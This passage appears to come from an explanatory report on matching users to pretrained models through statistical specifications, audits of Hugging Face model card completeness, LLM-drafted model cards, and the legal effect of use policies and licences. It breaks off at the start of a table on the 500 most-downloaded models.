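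3. Average the curves. The result is highest where the training inputs are most crowded.
4. Find a few synthetic points, each with a weight, whose combined curve lies close to that average. Storing the exact average would mean storing every training input.

For the last step, the computer looks for the points and weights that minimise

‖ (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, ·) − Σ *β*ⱼ *k*(*z*ⱼ, ·) ‖²

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *n* training inputs, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the *m* synthetic points, and *β*ⱼ is the weight of point *z*ⱼ. The first sum runs over the training inputs and the second over the synthetic points. The double bars denote length in the kernel space, where each curve is a single point.

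The user's computer summarises the user's own inputs in the same way, without needing labels, and sends only the summary. If it has points *u*ⱼ with weights *α*ⱼ, the squared distance between the two summaries is

Σ *β*ᵢ*β*ⱼ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) + Σ *α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ *k*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ) − 2 Σ *β*ᵢ*α*ⱼ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ)

with each sum running over all pairs of points. The repository needs only kernel values to calculate this, and the last term grows as the two sets of data overlap more.

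### An example with one number per input

Suppose every input is a single number and the kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2). One model's summary is a point at 0, another's is a point at 3, and the user's is a point at 1. Each point has weight 1, so the first two terms of the formula each equal 1.

| Model's summary | Kernel value with the user's point | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 | 2 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.79 |
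| 3 | exp(−4/2) ≈ 0.135 | 2 − 2 × 0.135 ≈ 1.73 |

The repository chooses the first model.

A repository needs a cut-off suited to its kernel, because the ranking alone doesn't show that the first model is close enough to be useful. With single points of weight 1, the squared distance can't exceed 2, so a model at 100 would look only slightly worse than the one at 3. The scale also depends on the kernel. With the wider kernel exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/200), the same two distances would be about 0.01 and 0.04.

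For text, the software first uses an embedding model to convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists. The kernel distance between two samples from one inbox will then be small even if they share no messages, unlike the total variation distance.

### When the user's data are a mixture

Now suppose half of the user's inputs are at 0 and half at 3. The squared distance to either model alone is about 0.49. If the repository combines the two models' summaries with weights of one half, the distance is 0, so it recommends both models.

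The user then has to combine the models' predictions. One method averages them. Another uses the synthetic points to train a selector that sends each new input to the model whose training data it most resembles. In the example, the selector would send inputs near 0 to the first model and inputs near 3 to the second. Users with some labelled data can also train a simple model of their own to combine the predictions.

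Zhou and Tan give a limit on the selector's errors, provided the user's data are a mixture of the models' data and the same rule determines the correct label everywhere. If each model is wrong on at most 5 per cent of its own kind of data, and the selector sends 8 per cent of inputs to the wrong model, the combination is wrong on at most 13 per cent of inputs.

### How well the matching works

Zhou and Tan tested the idea on 53 models that forecast sales. When a user had only 200 to 1,000 labelled examples, the closest model performed over 20 per cent better than one trained on the user's own data. With 8,000 examples, the user's own model was about as good as the best in the collection.

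Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beimingwu*, describe an open-source repository that handles the whole process, from submission to reuse. It held about 1,100 models in January 2024, all built from public datasets. The researchers tested it on three kinds of data:

- For sales forecasts, 53 shops acted as users. The full collection of 265 sales models came partly from the same shops' earlier data.
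- For images, they trained 50 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each model learned four categories, and each of 100 user tasks had six.
- For text, they trained 50 models on posts from internet newsgroups. Each model learned three broad topics, and each of ten user tasks had two.

Learnware's *Experiments and Examples* gives the results for users with no labelled data:

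| Test | Average model | Closest match | Several models, averaged | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (squared error, lower is better) | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.756 |
| Images (accuracy) | 34.5% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Text (accuracy) | 50.7% | 84.6% | 86.2% | 85.9% |

(The page gives the image results as error rates under the heading "Accuracy". The software package's guide has the same figures correctly labelled.)

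The closest model narrowed the gap between the average and best models by about half for sales, 71 per cent for images and 96 per cent for text. Averaging several models did better. The selector never beat the single closest model, despite its theoretical guarantee.

These tests favour the method because the users' data came from the same datasets as the models'. The average model is also a weak baseline, since few people choose at random. In the text test, a user could probably have found a good model from a card that listed its three topics. The sales test is more persuasive, because a user could rarely tell from a written description which other shop's customers have the most similar buying habits.

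In a second sales test, the models' training data and the users' data had different columns. The closest match had an error of 1.075, compared with 1.038 for the best model. The project's two pages give different errors for the average model, 1.459 and 1.149, so the benefit of matching is uncertain.

### Summaries for language models

A language model's skill is hard to infer from its inputs alone, since the same input can call for a translation or a summary. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learnware of Language Models*, therefore use a different specification. The publisher fine-tunes a small extra language model on the training data and records how its weights change, using under a million numbers. The user does the same with examples of their own task. The repository then chooses the model whose recorded changes are closest in direction to the user's.

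The researchers fine-tuned about 100 models, each with roughly 8 billion weights, for finance, medicine and mathematics. On 17 financial tasks, the chosen models averaged 66.6 out of 100. Randomly chosen models averaged 56.3, and the best model for each task would have averaged 67.8. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about nine times the size, averaged 58.4.

In medicine, models chosen by matching averaged 75.1 and randomly chosen models averaged 74.1, so matching made little difference. In mathematics, a large general model had the highest average, above even the best possible choice among the small models.

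The financial result probably overstates what an ordinary user would gain. The researchers had fine-tuned models on the training portions of many of the test datasets, so the pool often included a model already specialized for the task. They also built each user's record from all of the task's data, and the method needs answers as well as questions. A user with that many answered examples could test a shortlist of models directly, although running all 100 would be expensive. The large models in the comparison are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

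### The same inputs with different labels

Suppose two publishers train classifiers on the same 10,000 customer messages. One labels every refund request as a complaint, and the other labels only angry messages as complaints. If the summaries cover only the inputs, they are identical, so the repository can't use them to determine which model a firm wants. Tags won't distinguish the models either if both are tagged "text classification".

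Zhou and Tan respond by summarising pairs of inputs and model outputs. In the one-dimensional example, if one model labelled an input 0 and another labelled the same input 1, their summaries would be 0.79 apart instead of 0. *Learnware Specification via Label-aware Neural Embedding* (2025) also proposes a specification that takes labels into account.

To benefit from pairs, the firm would need labels for its own messages. Beimingwu's sample code for users summarises only the inputs. For users with little data, Zhou and Tan suggest that the repository send a few representative models, called anchors. The user runs them and reports scores such as precision and recall, and the repository then looks for models similar to the anchors that scored well. This could work with a few hundred labelled messages, but users would again have to test models themselves.

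Even with a single labelling rule, similar inputs don't guarantee similar accuracy. Zhou and Tan state a limit on the average loss when a user applies the closest model:

loss on the user's data ≤ *ε* + *U* × *η* + a term that shrinks as the summaries and datasets grow

where *ε* is the model's average loss on its own kind of data, *U* is the largest possible loss and *η* is the kernel distance. For this to hold, the loss must also change gradually from one input to the next, which their stated conditions don't require. A model could be right at 0 and wrong at 0.01, where the kernel distance is only about 0.01 but the loss rises from 0 to 1. The film-review classifier's fault with country names is of this kind, since two sentences that differ only in the country would probably have similar embeddings.

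### False summaries

The publisher produces the summary, and the repository never receives the training data, so it can't confirm that the summary describes that data. A publisher could train a poor classifier on film reviews and attach a summary of customer messages. The firm's search would then rank the classifier highly.

Publishers might have a reason to do this. Zhou and Tan envisage commercial repositories that pay publishers according to how much people use their models, which would reward publishers whose summaries match popular tasks. An honest publisher could also make a mistake, for example by summarising the data before removing duplicates.

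The proponents rely on quality checks at submission. According to Tan, Liu and colleagues, Beimingwu checks that the specification is present and runs the model in an isolated environment. These checks can catch a broken model but not a false summary in the correct format. Zhou and Tan also suggest validating a model's performance before accepting it. They acknowledge that their theory assumes good models and that quality assurance needs further work.

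Tan, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future repository could derive the specification from the uploaded model's behaviour. They propose this to save publishers effort, but it would also make cheating harder. Until then, the firm's best protection is to test the recommended model on its own labelled messages.

### What the privacy proof covers

A summary made of synthetic points could still contain copies of real inputs. Lei, Tan and Zhou (2024), in *On the Ability of Developers’ Training Data Preservation of Learnware*, prove that the probability of an exact copy is zero under three conditions:

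- The kernel is Gaussian. With the similar Laplacian kernel, the summary is certain to contain a training input.
- The data are continuous, like exact weights or temperatures. If a column has only a few possible values, such as a number of children, the summary must have fewer points than there are possible values.
- The number of synthetic points is less than half the number of training inputs (*m* < *n*/2).

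The one-dimensional example shows why the second condition matters. If every training input were 0, the best summary would be a point at 0, which would reveal all the inputs.

Lei and colleagues also show that near-copies become less likely as the summary gets smaller. But a smaller summary describes the data less accurately, so they recommend at least √*n* points, or 100 for 10,000 training inputs.

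They then consider an attacker who wants to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or to guess a missing detail of it. The attacker has one summary and knows the general distribution of the data. The attacker lists every dataset that could have produced the summary and picks one according to its probability. Lei and colleagues conclude that publishing the summary instead of the data removes nearly all of the risk if *m* is at most *n*/2. Their printed formula for the membership attack supports this only below about *n*/4, but a summary of √*n* points is much smaller than that for any large dataset.

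The proof by Lei and colleagues covers only the attacks they analyse. It does not establish differential privacy, the standard guarantee that adding or removing one person's record would hardly change the probability of any published result. That guarantee limits what any attacker could learn about one person's presence in the data, but it depends on random noise, which Lei and colleagues argue would make such small summaries much worse for finding models.

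The proof also doesn't automatically extend to other specifications. Beimingwu uses a different kernel for images, and the language-model method publishes weight changes learned from the data. Li and colleagues cite the proof to support their histograms, which are neither synthetic points nor built with a Gaussian kernel.

It also does not cover the model itself. Someone might recover training data from the weights, a risk that Zhou and Tan acknowledge but consider small. Any useful summary also reveals what the data are like overall. A clinic that publishes one may disclose that most of its patients are over 80, even if nobody can identify a patient.

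### What a specification and a card each tell a user

| The firm's question | Statistical specification | Written card |
|---|---|---|
| Are my messages like the training data? | A measured distance | A description, if the publisher wrote one |
| What do the labels mean? | At most a pattern of outputs | A definition, if the publisher wrote one |
| How often is the model wrong, and for whom? | Nothing | Test results, if reported |
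| Has the publisher excluded my use? | Nothing | A list of out-of-scope uses, if included |
| Can I check the answer myself? | Only by testing the model | Partly, if the test data are public |

A specification measures one precondition that publishers find hard to put into words, the similarity of the inputs. It contains no postcondition. It also gives the firm a distance without explaining it, so staff couldn't tell whether a large distance came from the language, the subject or the length of the messages.

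The three invented cards from the firm's search show how model cards and statistical summaries could be used together. Model B, the detector of angry phone calls, might have a summary close to that of the firm's messages because callers and writers complain about similar things, but only its card shows how badly it does on written complaints. Model C's card doesn't describe the training data, but a truthful summary could show whether that data resembled the firm's messages and so help the firm decide whether to try C.

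In the Learnware package, the statistical summary is a single file stored with the model. A publisher on Hugging Face could upload one next to the README, but the site's search would not use it, so a firm looking for a model would itself have to compare the summary with its task data.

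## Whether publishers complete their cards, and what makes them do so

A statistical summary can't replace a written card, but even the publishers of popular models leave out much of what users need to know.

### What software finds in 97,940 models

In the largest recent audit, which appeared in July 2026, Erfan and colleagues used a program to produce an AI bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licence and documentation, similar to the lists that software companies keep of the code in their products.

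The program comes from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. A user enters a model's name, and the program collects the metadata, configuration, licence, links and card text from Hugging Face. It sorts what it finds into the fields of a standard format called CycloneDX, then scores the result out of 100 according to how many fields have an entry:

| Category | Points available | Average result | Average points |
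|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic details, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model-card fields | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and files | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The average points add up to about 57. The program then cuts a model's score by 10 per cent if two or three critical fields are empty, or by 20 per cent if four or more are. It also cuts it by 5 per cent if at least five important fields are empty. After these penalties, the average score was 54.31.

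That total flatters the publishers. The required fields describe the inventory itself, including its format and serial number, so every model gets the full 20 points for them. No model scored below 46.60, however little its publisher had written. The average of 19.51 per cent for the model-card fields is more informative, and the results for single fields more informative still:

| Field | Models with an entry |
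|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
| Performance metrics | 0% |

Nearly every model had an entry for its description, but only 211 of these entries, or 0.22 per cent, contained more than placeholder text.

The zeros are hard to believe. Hugging Face reports an accuracy in its card for the film-review classifier, and Wu and colleagues found sections on intended use, misuse and limitations in the card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator. Both models are almost certainly among the 97,940. The program probably failed to recognise such sections or had no rule for moving them into the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its rules may affect which fields have entries. They inspected 100 of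 the inventories by hand, but they compared the scores with the program's reports, not the cards, so they could not have noticed text the program had missed.

The figure of 19.51 per cent therefore measures what this program could extract, and people reading the same cards would probably find more. It still matters to anyone comparing thousands of models automatically, because a search tool can use only the statements that software can find.

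Text-generating language models make up 84 per cent of the sample, so they largely determine the averages. The small firm is looking for a text classifier, and text classifiers did better. By the study's counts, 455 of 1,266 text classifiers (36 per cent) had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 16 per cent of text generators.

### Smaller audits since 2025

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent". More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation and the computing power it needs. About 65 per cent covered safety tests, and about 60 per cent covered bias and out-of-scope uses. Many of the entries on safety, bias and limitations were superficial.

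Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models grade the public documentation that a web search found for 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. Some large developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, scored about 80 per cent, while most publishers scored below 60. Safety tests and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, account for 45 of the 100 points and out-of-scope uses for only 3, so a publisher could describe a complaint classifier perfectly and still get a poor score.

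In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with what AI ethics experts want developers to explain. They listed 43 requirements, drawn mainly from 26 ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks, and read ten cards. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, one of which describes a version of the film-review classifier. The other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

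Almost all ten cards stated the intended uses. Fewer listed limitations or unsuitable uses, such as fact-checking or making decisions without a person involved. None explained how a user could interpret the model's predictions, and only one reported an audit. Some of the 43 requirements, such as the one on how people learn that they are talking to a machine, apply more to a finished product than to a model. The publisher of a small classifier could reasonably skip those requirements, but could not reasonably leave out the unsuitable uses.

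Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from popular models. A language model sorted their contents under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and the researchers corrected the sorting by hand. All 48 cards described the primary intended uses, but 19 did not mention out-of-scope uses. Forty-four had no results for combinations of factors, such as older men in the smile detector's card. Forty-five gave no decision threshold, though many of these models generate text or images and have no threshold to report. The researchers chose these cards for their quality, so ordinary cards are probably less complete.

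### The audits of 2022

Two older audits describe Hugging Face in 2022. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. The documents were 50 Hugging Face cards, 28 companies' cards, 24 cards on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 30 GitHub model descriptions that did not mention model cards.

More than half of the documents stated the intended uses, but only 32 per cent listed out-of-scope uses and 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 per cent reported a measurement to support their claims about ethics. Of the 22 kinds of information, 18 were missing from more than half of the documents.

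*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered far more models in less depth. Of the 74,970 models found on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, 32,111 (42.8 per cent) had a card, although the paper's text also gives the figure as 44.2 per cent. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords and found a training section in 74.3 per cent, a limitations section in 17.4 per cent and an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Limitations and evaluation sections were more common in the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, at 39 per cent and 47 per cent. Of the sections on uses, 58.2 per cent described the model's task and 8.1 per cent covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

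### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Published | Sample | Method | Result for intended or unsuitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads | Program that extracts fields | Intended use in 0%, probably a fault of the program |
| Toma and colleagues | 2026 | 48 long cards for popular models | Language model sorts the text, people correct it | Intended uses in all 48, out-of-scope uses in 29 |
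| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 Hugging Face cards | Three grades for each topic | Out-of-scope uses in about 60% |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 2025 | 10 praised or trending cards | Comparison with 43 requirements | Intended uses in almost all, unsuitable uses in fewer |
| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | 74,970 models from October 2022, of which 32,111 had cards | Keyword search for sections | Limitations in 17.4% of cards; misuse in 8.1% of the sections on uses |
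| Bhat and colleagues | 2023 | 132 cards and other model descriptions | 22 yes-or-no questions | Intended uses in more than half, out-of-scope uses in 32% |

Coverage of out-of-scope uses rises from 32 to 60 per cent in the table, but this may not mean that publishers have improved. None of these audits repeated an earlier one on a comparable sample, and several other differences could explain the gap.

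Some audits count all models, while others count only cards and so leave out publishers who wrote no card. If 17.4 per cent of 32,111 cards had a limitations section, that is about 5,600 cards, but only 7.5 per cent of all 74,970 models.

The results also depend on which cards are sampled. Mamirov and colleagues describe their 100 cards as diverse but don't explain how they picked them. More than 90 per cent of those cards reported evaluation results, compared with 15.4 per cent in the 2022 count. Publishers may have improved, but the difference is so large that the later sample probably also contained better-documented models.

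The audits also covered different kinds of information. "This model accepts at most 512 tokens" is a limitation, "sorts customer messages" is an intended use, and "not for deciding who gets a refund" is an out-of-scope use. A publisher can easily include one of these and omit the other two.

A keyword search may count a template heading even if the publisher wrote nothing under it, and it may miss information under an unusual heading. Mamirov and colleagues found 97 different headings for information about usage in their 100 cards. Human readers have fewer of these problems, but their results also depend on the rules they use. Bhat and colleagues generally did not follow links to research papers, and 45 of their 132 documents linked to a paper without summarising it.

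### Presence, specificity and accuracy

An audit can ask whether a card has an entry on a topic, whether the entry is specific enough to act on, and whether it is true. Suppose a complaint classifier does badly on very short messages. These invented entries show the difference:

| Quality of the entry | Text under "Out-of-scope uses" |
|---|---|
| Present but vague | This model may not be suitable for every application. |
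| Specific | Do not use on messages under five tokens. In a test on 400 such messages, half of them complaints, the model missed 90 of the 200 complaints. |
| Specific and accurate | The same text, where someone else has repeated the test on the same model and got about the same result |

Most of the audits would count the vague entry as present. A firm can use the specific entry to route short messages to its staff, but that entry could still be false, for example if the publisher tested an earlier version of the model.

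Auditors mostly check whether information is present, because that is easier than judging its quality. Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how clearly and accurately publishers had described their models, but the judges disagreed too often, so they switched to yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there. They still noticed large differences in quality, as between two cards from the software company Salesforce. In one, Salesforce reported that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but gave no details or test results. In the other, for its language model CTRL, Salesforce described how outside organisations had reviewed the model before release and what the company had done to reduce misuse.

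Cards for popular models contain more warnings, but not all of them are useful. Among the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2 per cent of the limitations sections, compared with 11.6 per cent for all cards. A typical disclaimer is that a model is "not intended for production", which protects the publisher more than it informs the user. But the popular models' limitations sections were also more likely to describe limits of the training data, with 51.4 per cent doing so compared with 30.1 per cent for all cards.

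None of the six audits ran the models to check what the cards claimed. Kadasi and colleagues did run popular sentiment classifiers, but not on the publishers' test data. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often statements in model cards are false.

### Why publishers leave sections out

Mamirov and colleagues suggest several reasons why publishers leave cards incomplete. Documentation takes time that companies would rather spend on the product, and publishing details about data or training may help competitors. The information is often spread over teams that rarely work together. Publishers also face several competing templates, and hardly anyone checks the result. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

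Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers see the card as a marketing tool. This would explain why the ten cards they read described capabilities so much better than limits. A publisher who admits that a classifier misses sarcastic complaints may lose users to a competitor who never tested for sarcasm.

The audits contain some evidence on why publishers complete parts of their cards. Publishers often include what their software writes for them. In 2022, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and two automatic training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, had produced 542 of them.

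Publishers also tend to complete more of the card when they have already described the model elsewhere. Erfan and colleagues found an entry for technical limitations in the cards of 49 per cent of models that listed both a paper and a dataset, compared with 7 per cent of models that listed neither. A publisher with a paper can copy the paper's discussion of limitations into the card. Researchers may also be more used to writing about the weaknesses of their work.

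Labeling a file a model card seems to make little difference to what it covers. In the 2022 sample, Hugging Face's cards contained about as much information as the GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Companies and the GitHub publishers who chose to adopt model cards covered more of the topics. Bhat and colleagues think this may reflect company requirements or the publishers' own motivation, which Hugging Face can't create by labeling a page.

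Writing a basic card does not take long. A Hugging Face employee who wrote 42 cards for an experiment averaged 40 minutes per card, but the employee was experienced and was describing models that already existed. If a publisher has never tested a model on different groups of customers, running the test will take much longer than writing the paragraph that reports it.

### Do better cards attract more users?

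Publishers would have a stronger reason to write good cards if doing so led more people to download their models. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding new cards to 42 models. All were among the 5,000 most downloaded, and each had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words.

The employee, who is also one of the paper's authors, uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 in the following week. For comparison, the researchers randomly chose 92 similar models and left their cards alone. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and calculated

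effect = change for models with new cards − change for comparison models

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as growth in Hugging Face's traffic.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent for the models with new cards and 2.4 per cent for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent for the models with new cards (95 per cent range 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

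Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is unconvincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few large rises could account for much of the average increase. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a card can increase downloads, but not that a publisher should expect a rise of 29 per cent.

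The experiment also cannot show that the new users chose well. Someone might download a model because its card makes it look professional, then use it for a job the card excludes.

In 2026, Wu and colleagues looked for a link between documentation and popularity in a much larger sample. They started with about 2.67 million models and kept the 66,909 that were at least six months old, had at least two likes and took up at least 300 mebibytes. They compared the top 10 per cent, by downloads and separately by likes, with the bottom 80 per cent.

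Popular models had longer cards. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median card length was 451 words for popular models and 234 for the others. When it was measured by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and to GitHub.

The two groups still overlap a great deal. The study measures the difference in length with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. It compares every popular card with every unpopular one and subtracts the share of pairs in which the popular card is shorter from the share in which it is longer. The result for downloads was 0.296, so the popular card is longer in about 65 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

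Wu and colleagues state that these are correlations. A long card may attract users, but a publisher with many users also has more reason to answer their questions in the card. A well-known company may attract users through its name and also employ people to write documentation. They grouped publishers by type, such as companies and universities, but did not otherwise account for their reputations.

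It also didn't measure whether cards described intended uses or limits. A keyword search of a sample of 18 popular cards found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The researchers didn't run this search on unpopular cards, so we can't tell whether popular models are better documented in that respect.

Another study, of 500 leading models and their cards, policies and licences, found that popularity does not predict safety documentation. This can be true even if well-known models have longer cards than obscure ones, because the study compares popular models with one another. Most of the 500 would probably fall within the top 10 per cent of the larger sample, which contains about 6,700 models.

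The two studies also measure different things, since a publisher can double a card's length with code examples and links without mentioning any risks. The results of the 2022 audits differ in a similar way. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more likely than other cards to have a limitations section, but Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between models in the top 100 and those ranked from 101 to 370.

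Downloads therefore give publishers some reason to write more, but little reason to write about the subjects that might put users off.

### Reminders while people work

Bhat and colleagues thought that publishers neglect documentation partly because they leave it until the model is finished. The researchers built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, which data scientists use to write code and notes together in files called notebooks.

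DocML shows the headings of a model card in a panel beside the code. Data scientists can hover over a heading for an explanation or follow a link to a good example. They can also connect a section to the code it describes, which makes it easier to find what needs updating after the code changes. When they export the card, DocML warns them about empty sections.

To test DocML, the researchers recruited 16 people who had used notebooks and shared at least one model. Half of them used the tool. Everyone received an incomplete card that contradicted the code on the programming library, the training settings and the description of the data. The participants did not know about the contradictions. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

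Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight people without DocML did. But a technical problem kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may not explain that person's addition.

DocML did not help people find the errors. Each group had eight people, who could each correct three contradictions, for a total of 24 possible corrections. The group with DocML made 9 and the group without it made 10. The tool did make it easier to find the relevant code, and most people who used it kept their notes and their card consistent with each other. But its warning appears only for empty sections, so it doesn't flag a section that gives the wrong training settings.

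A 40-minute exercise with sixteen people can't show how publishers would behave over months, but it suggests that reminders can change which topics people cover without making what they write more accurate.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can now write much of a model card. Toma and colleagues built MCTidy, which reorganises an existing card under standard headings, and MCGenie, which writes a new card from the files in a model's repository and any research paper about the model.

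MCTidy kept a median of 93.8 per cent of the information in the 48 cards, but less than half in the worst case. In 15 of the cards, it added or changed information about the intended users, often by writing a list such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" where the card had only a short list or none. It also made mistakes in 15 of the ethics sections, and in 10 of those it copied the template's instructions as if they were the publisher's words.

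To test MCGenie, the researchers removed the original cards and gave the remaining files to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told it to cite a file for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" if the files contained no answer.

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 resolved disagreements. By this check, 26 of the 48 cards were entirely correct. The other 22 had one to three incorrect sections each, about 31 in total. Each card has roughly 34 sections, so the incorrect ones make up about 2 per cent of all sections, but they appear in 46 per cent of the cards.

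These figures are approximate because Gemini was judging its own work and the researchers did not confirm by hand that each reported error was real. The judges also checked the cards only against the files, so if a publisher's paper overstated a classifier's accuracy, a card that repeated the figure would count as correct.

About 60 per cent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23 per cent were guesses; in one card, MCGenie inferred the model's language from its name. Most of the rest were citations that the judges couldn't verify, sometimes because the researchers had removed files that the judges couldn't read.

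A model's files sometimes contradict one another. According to the card that MCGenie produced for Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, the model divides sound into 80 frequency channels. The research paper gives the same number, but the configuration file has 128. The configuration is probably the better guide, because software uses it to run the model. A developer who followed the card would prepare the audio in the wrong format.

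MCGenie also filled in intended uses too readily. Twenty-six of the models had a research paper. When the researchers removed those papers and ran the tool again, it left the section on out-of-scope uses blank for 19 of the 26 but wrote an intended use for every one. It had little more than code and configuration files to draw on, so these intended uses were probably guesses, and readers would take them for the publisher's decisions.

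The original cards were better on warnings, with only 3 of the 48 lacking caveats, compared with 12 of the generated ones. A publisher may know from experience that a model fails on noisy recordings and have written this down only in the card.

### Are fuller cards truer?

A longer card contains more statements that could be wrong. Suppose each statement has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. A card with five statements will be entirely correct about 90 per cent of the time, and a card with 34 statements only about half the time. The longer card gives the user more to check, though it may still be far more useful.

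A language model writing a card can also fill in a section without knowing the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *MetaGAI*. They assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. Language models compiled a reference card from all three sources. Other language models then wrote a card from the paper alone, and the researchers compared these cards with the references.

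They found that systems that produce more complete cards tend to be less faithful to the source. They measured completeness as the share of fields in the reference card that the new card also fills, so an invented entry counts as much as a correct one, as it would in most audits of human-written cards.

If repositories rewarded publishers for the number of completed fields, publishers could earn the full reward by having a language model fill every blank. Language models could produce better cards if repositories penalized unsupported answers more than honest blanks. For instance, a repository could accept "not tested on short messages" as a complete entry.

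The small firm could use a language model to draft a card for its own complaint classifier. The draft could include the architecture, maximum input length and training settings, provided someone checked each one against the files. The staff would have to write the intended uses and exclusions themselves.

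## Use policies and licences, and whether users keep to stated uses

If the small firm publishes its complaint classifier, its staff might want to include the sentence "Do not use this model to decide who gets a refund." They could put it in the model card, the licence or an acceptable use policy, which is a publisher's list of permitted and prohibited uses. The sentence's legal effect would depend on which document it was in.

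A warning in a model card is advice. Users don't agree to the card, so a shop that ignores the warning breaks no promise to the firm that published it. The warning could still matter if one of the shop's customers sued, because it would be evidence that the shop could have known about the risk.

An acceptable use policy binds the people who agreed to it. A publisher can easily prove agreement if users tick a box when they open an account, but proving it is much harder if the policy is only a link on a web page. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are reluctant to enforce linked terms that a user had no real notice of, and cite a 2014 case that the bookseller Barnes & Noble lost.

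Licence conditions can apply even if users never ticked a box to accept them. Copyright law forbids people to copy or share a protected work without permission, and an open licence gives everyone that permission on certain conditions. Someone who breaks a condition may lose the permission and become liable for infringement. But no court has settled whether copyright protects model weights, since copyright normally requires a human author. If weights aren't protected, users need no copyright permission, and to enforce the conditions the publisher has to prove that users agreed to a contract.

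| | Advice in a card | Acceptable use policy | Licence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody | Whoever agreed to it | Anyone who relies on the licence to copy, change or share the model |
| How agreement arises | It doesn't | By opening an account, ticking a box or accepting a licence that includes the policy | By making use of the permission |
| What can follow a breach | Nothing from the publisher, though others may use the warning as evidence | A closed account, loss of the licence or a claim for breach of contract | Loss of permission and, if copyright protects the weights, a claim for infringement |

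### Why publishers list prohibitions

Meta can't state Llama 4's intended use in one line, as the firm can for its classifier, because Llama 4 is a general-purpose language model. It can sort complaints, draft the replies, translate them into Dutch or write code for the firm's website, depending on the instruction the user types. Any list of intended uses would be out of date as soon as someone thought of a new instruction.

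Listing what users must not do is easier than listing what they may do. Meta's policy for Llama 4 prohibits uses that break the law, cause harm, infringe people's rights or deceive. The policy is part of the model's licence, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy.

A list of prohibited uses doesn't replace a statement of intended use. The firm can learn from Meta's policy that it is allowed to use Llama 4 to sort complaints, but not whether the model would sort them well.

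Use policies vary in which uses they restrict. Chae and colleagues compared the policies for five families of models, all of which cover harm, lawbreaking and deception. DeepSeek's also covers military use, and Stable Diffusion's, for an image generator, covers medical and legal uses. Stable Diffusion's policy is part of an OpenRAIL licence, one of several "responsible AI" licences that let people copy, change and sell a model but forbid particular uses. A developer who replaces one model with another has to read the new model's policy.

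### What comes with the 500 most popular models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026:

| Item | Models | Share |
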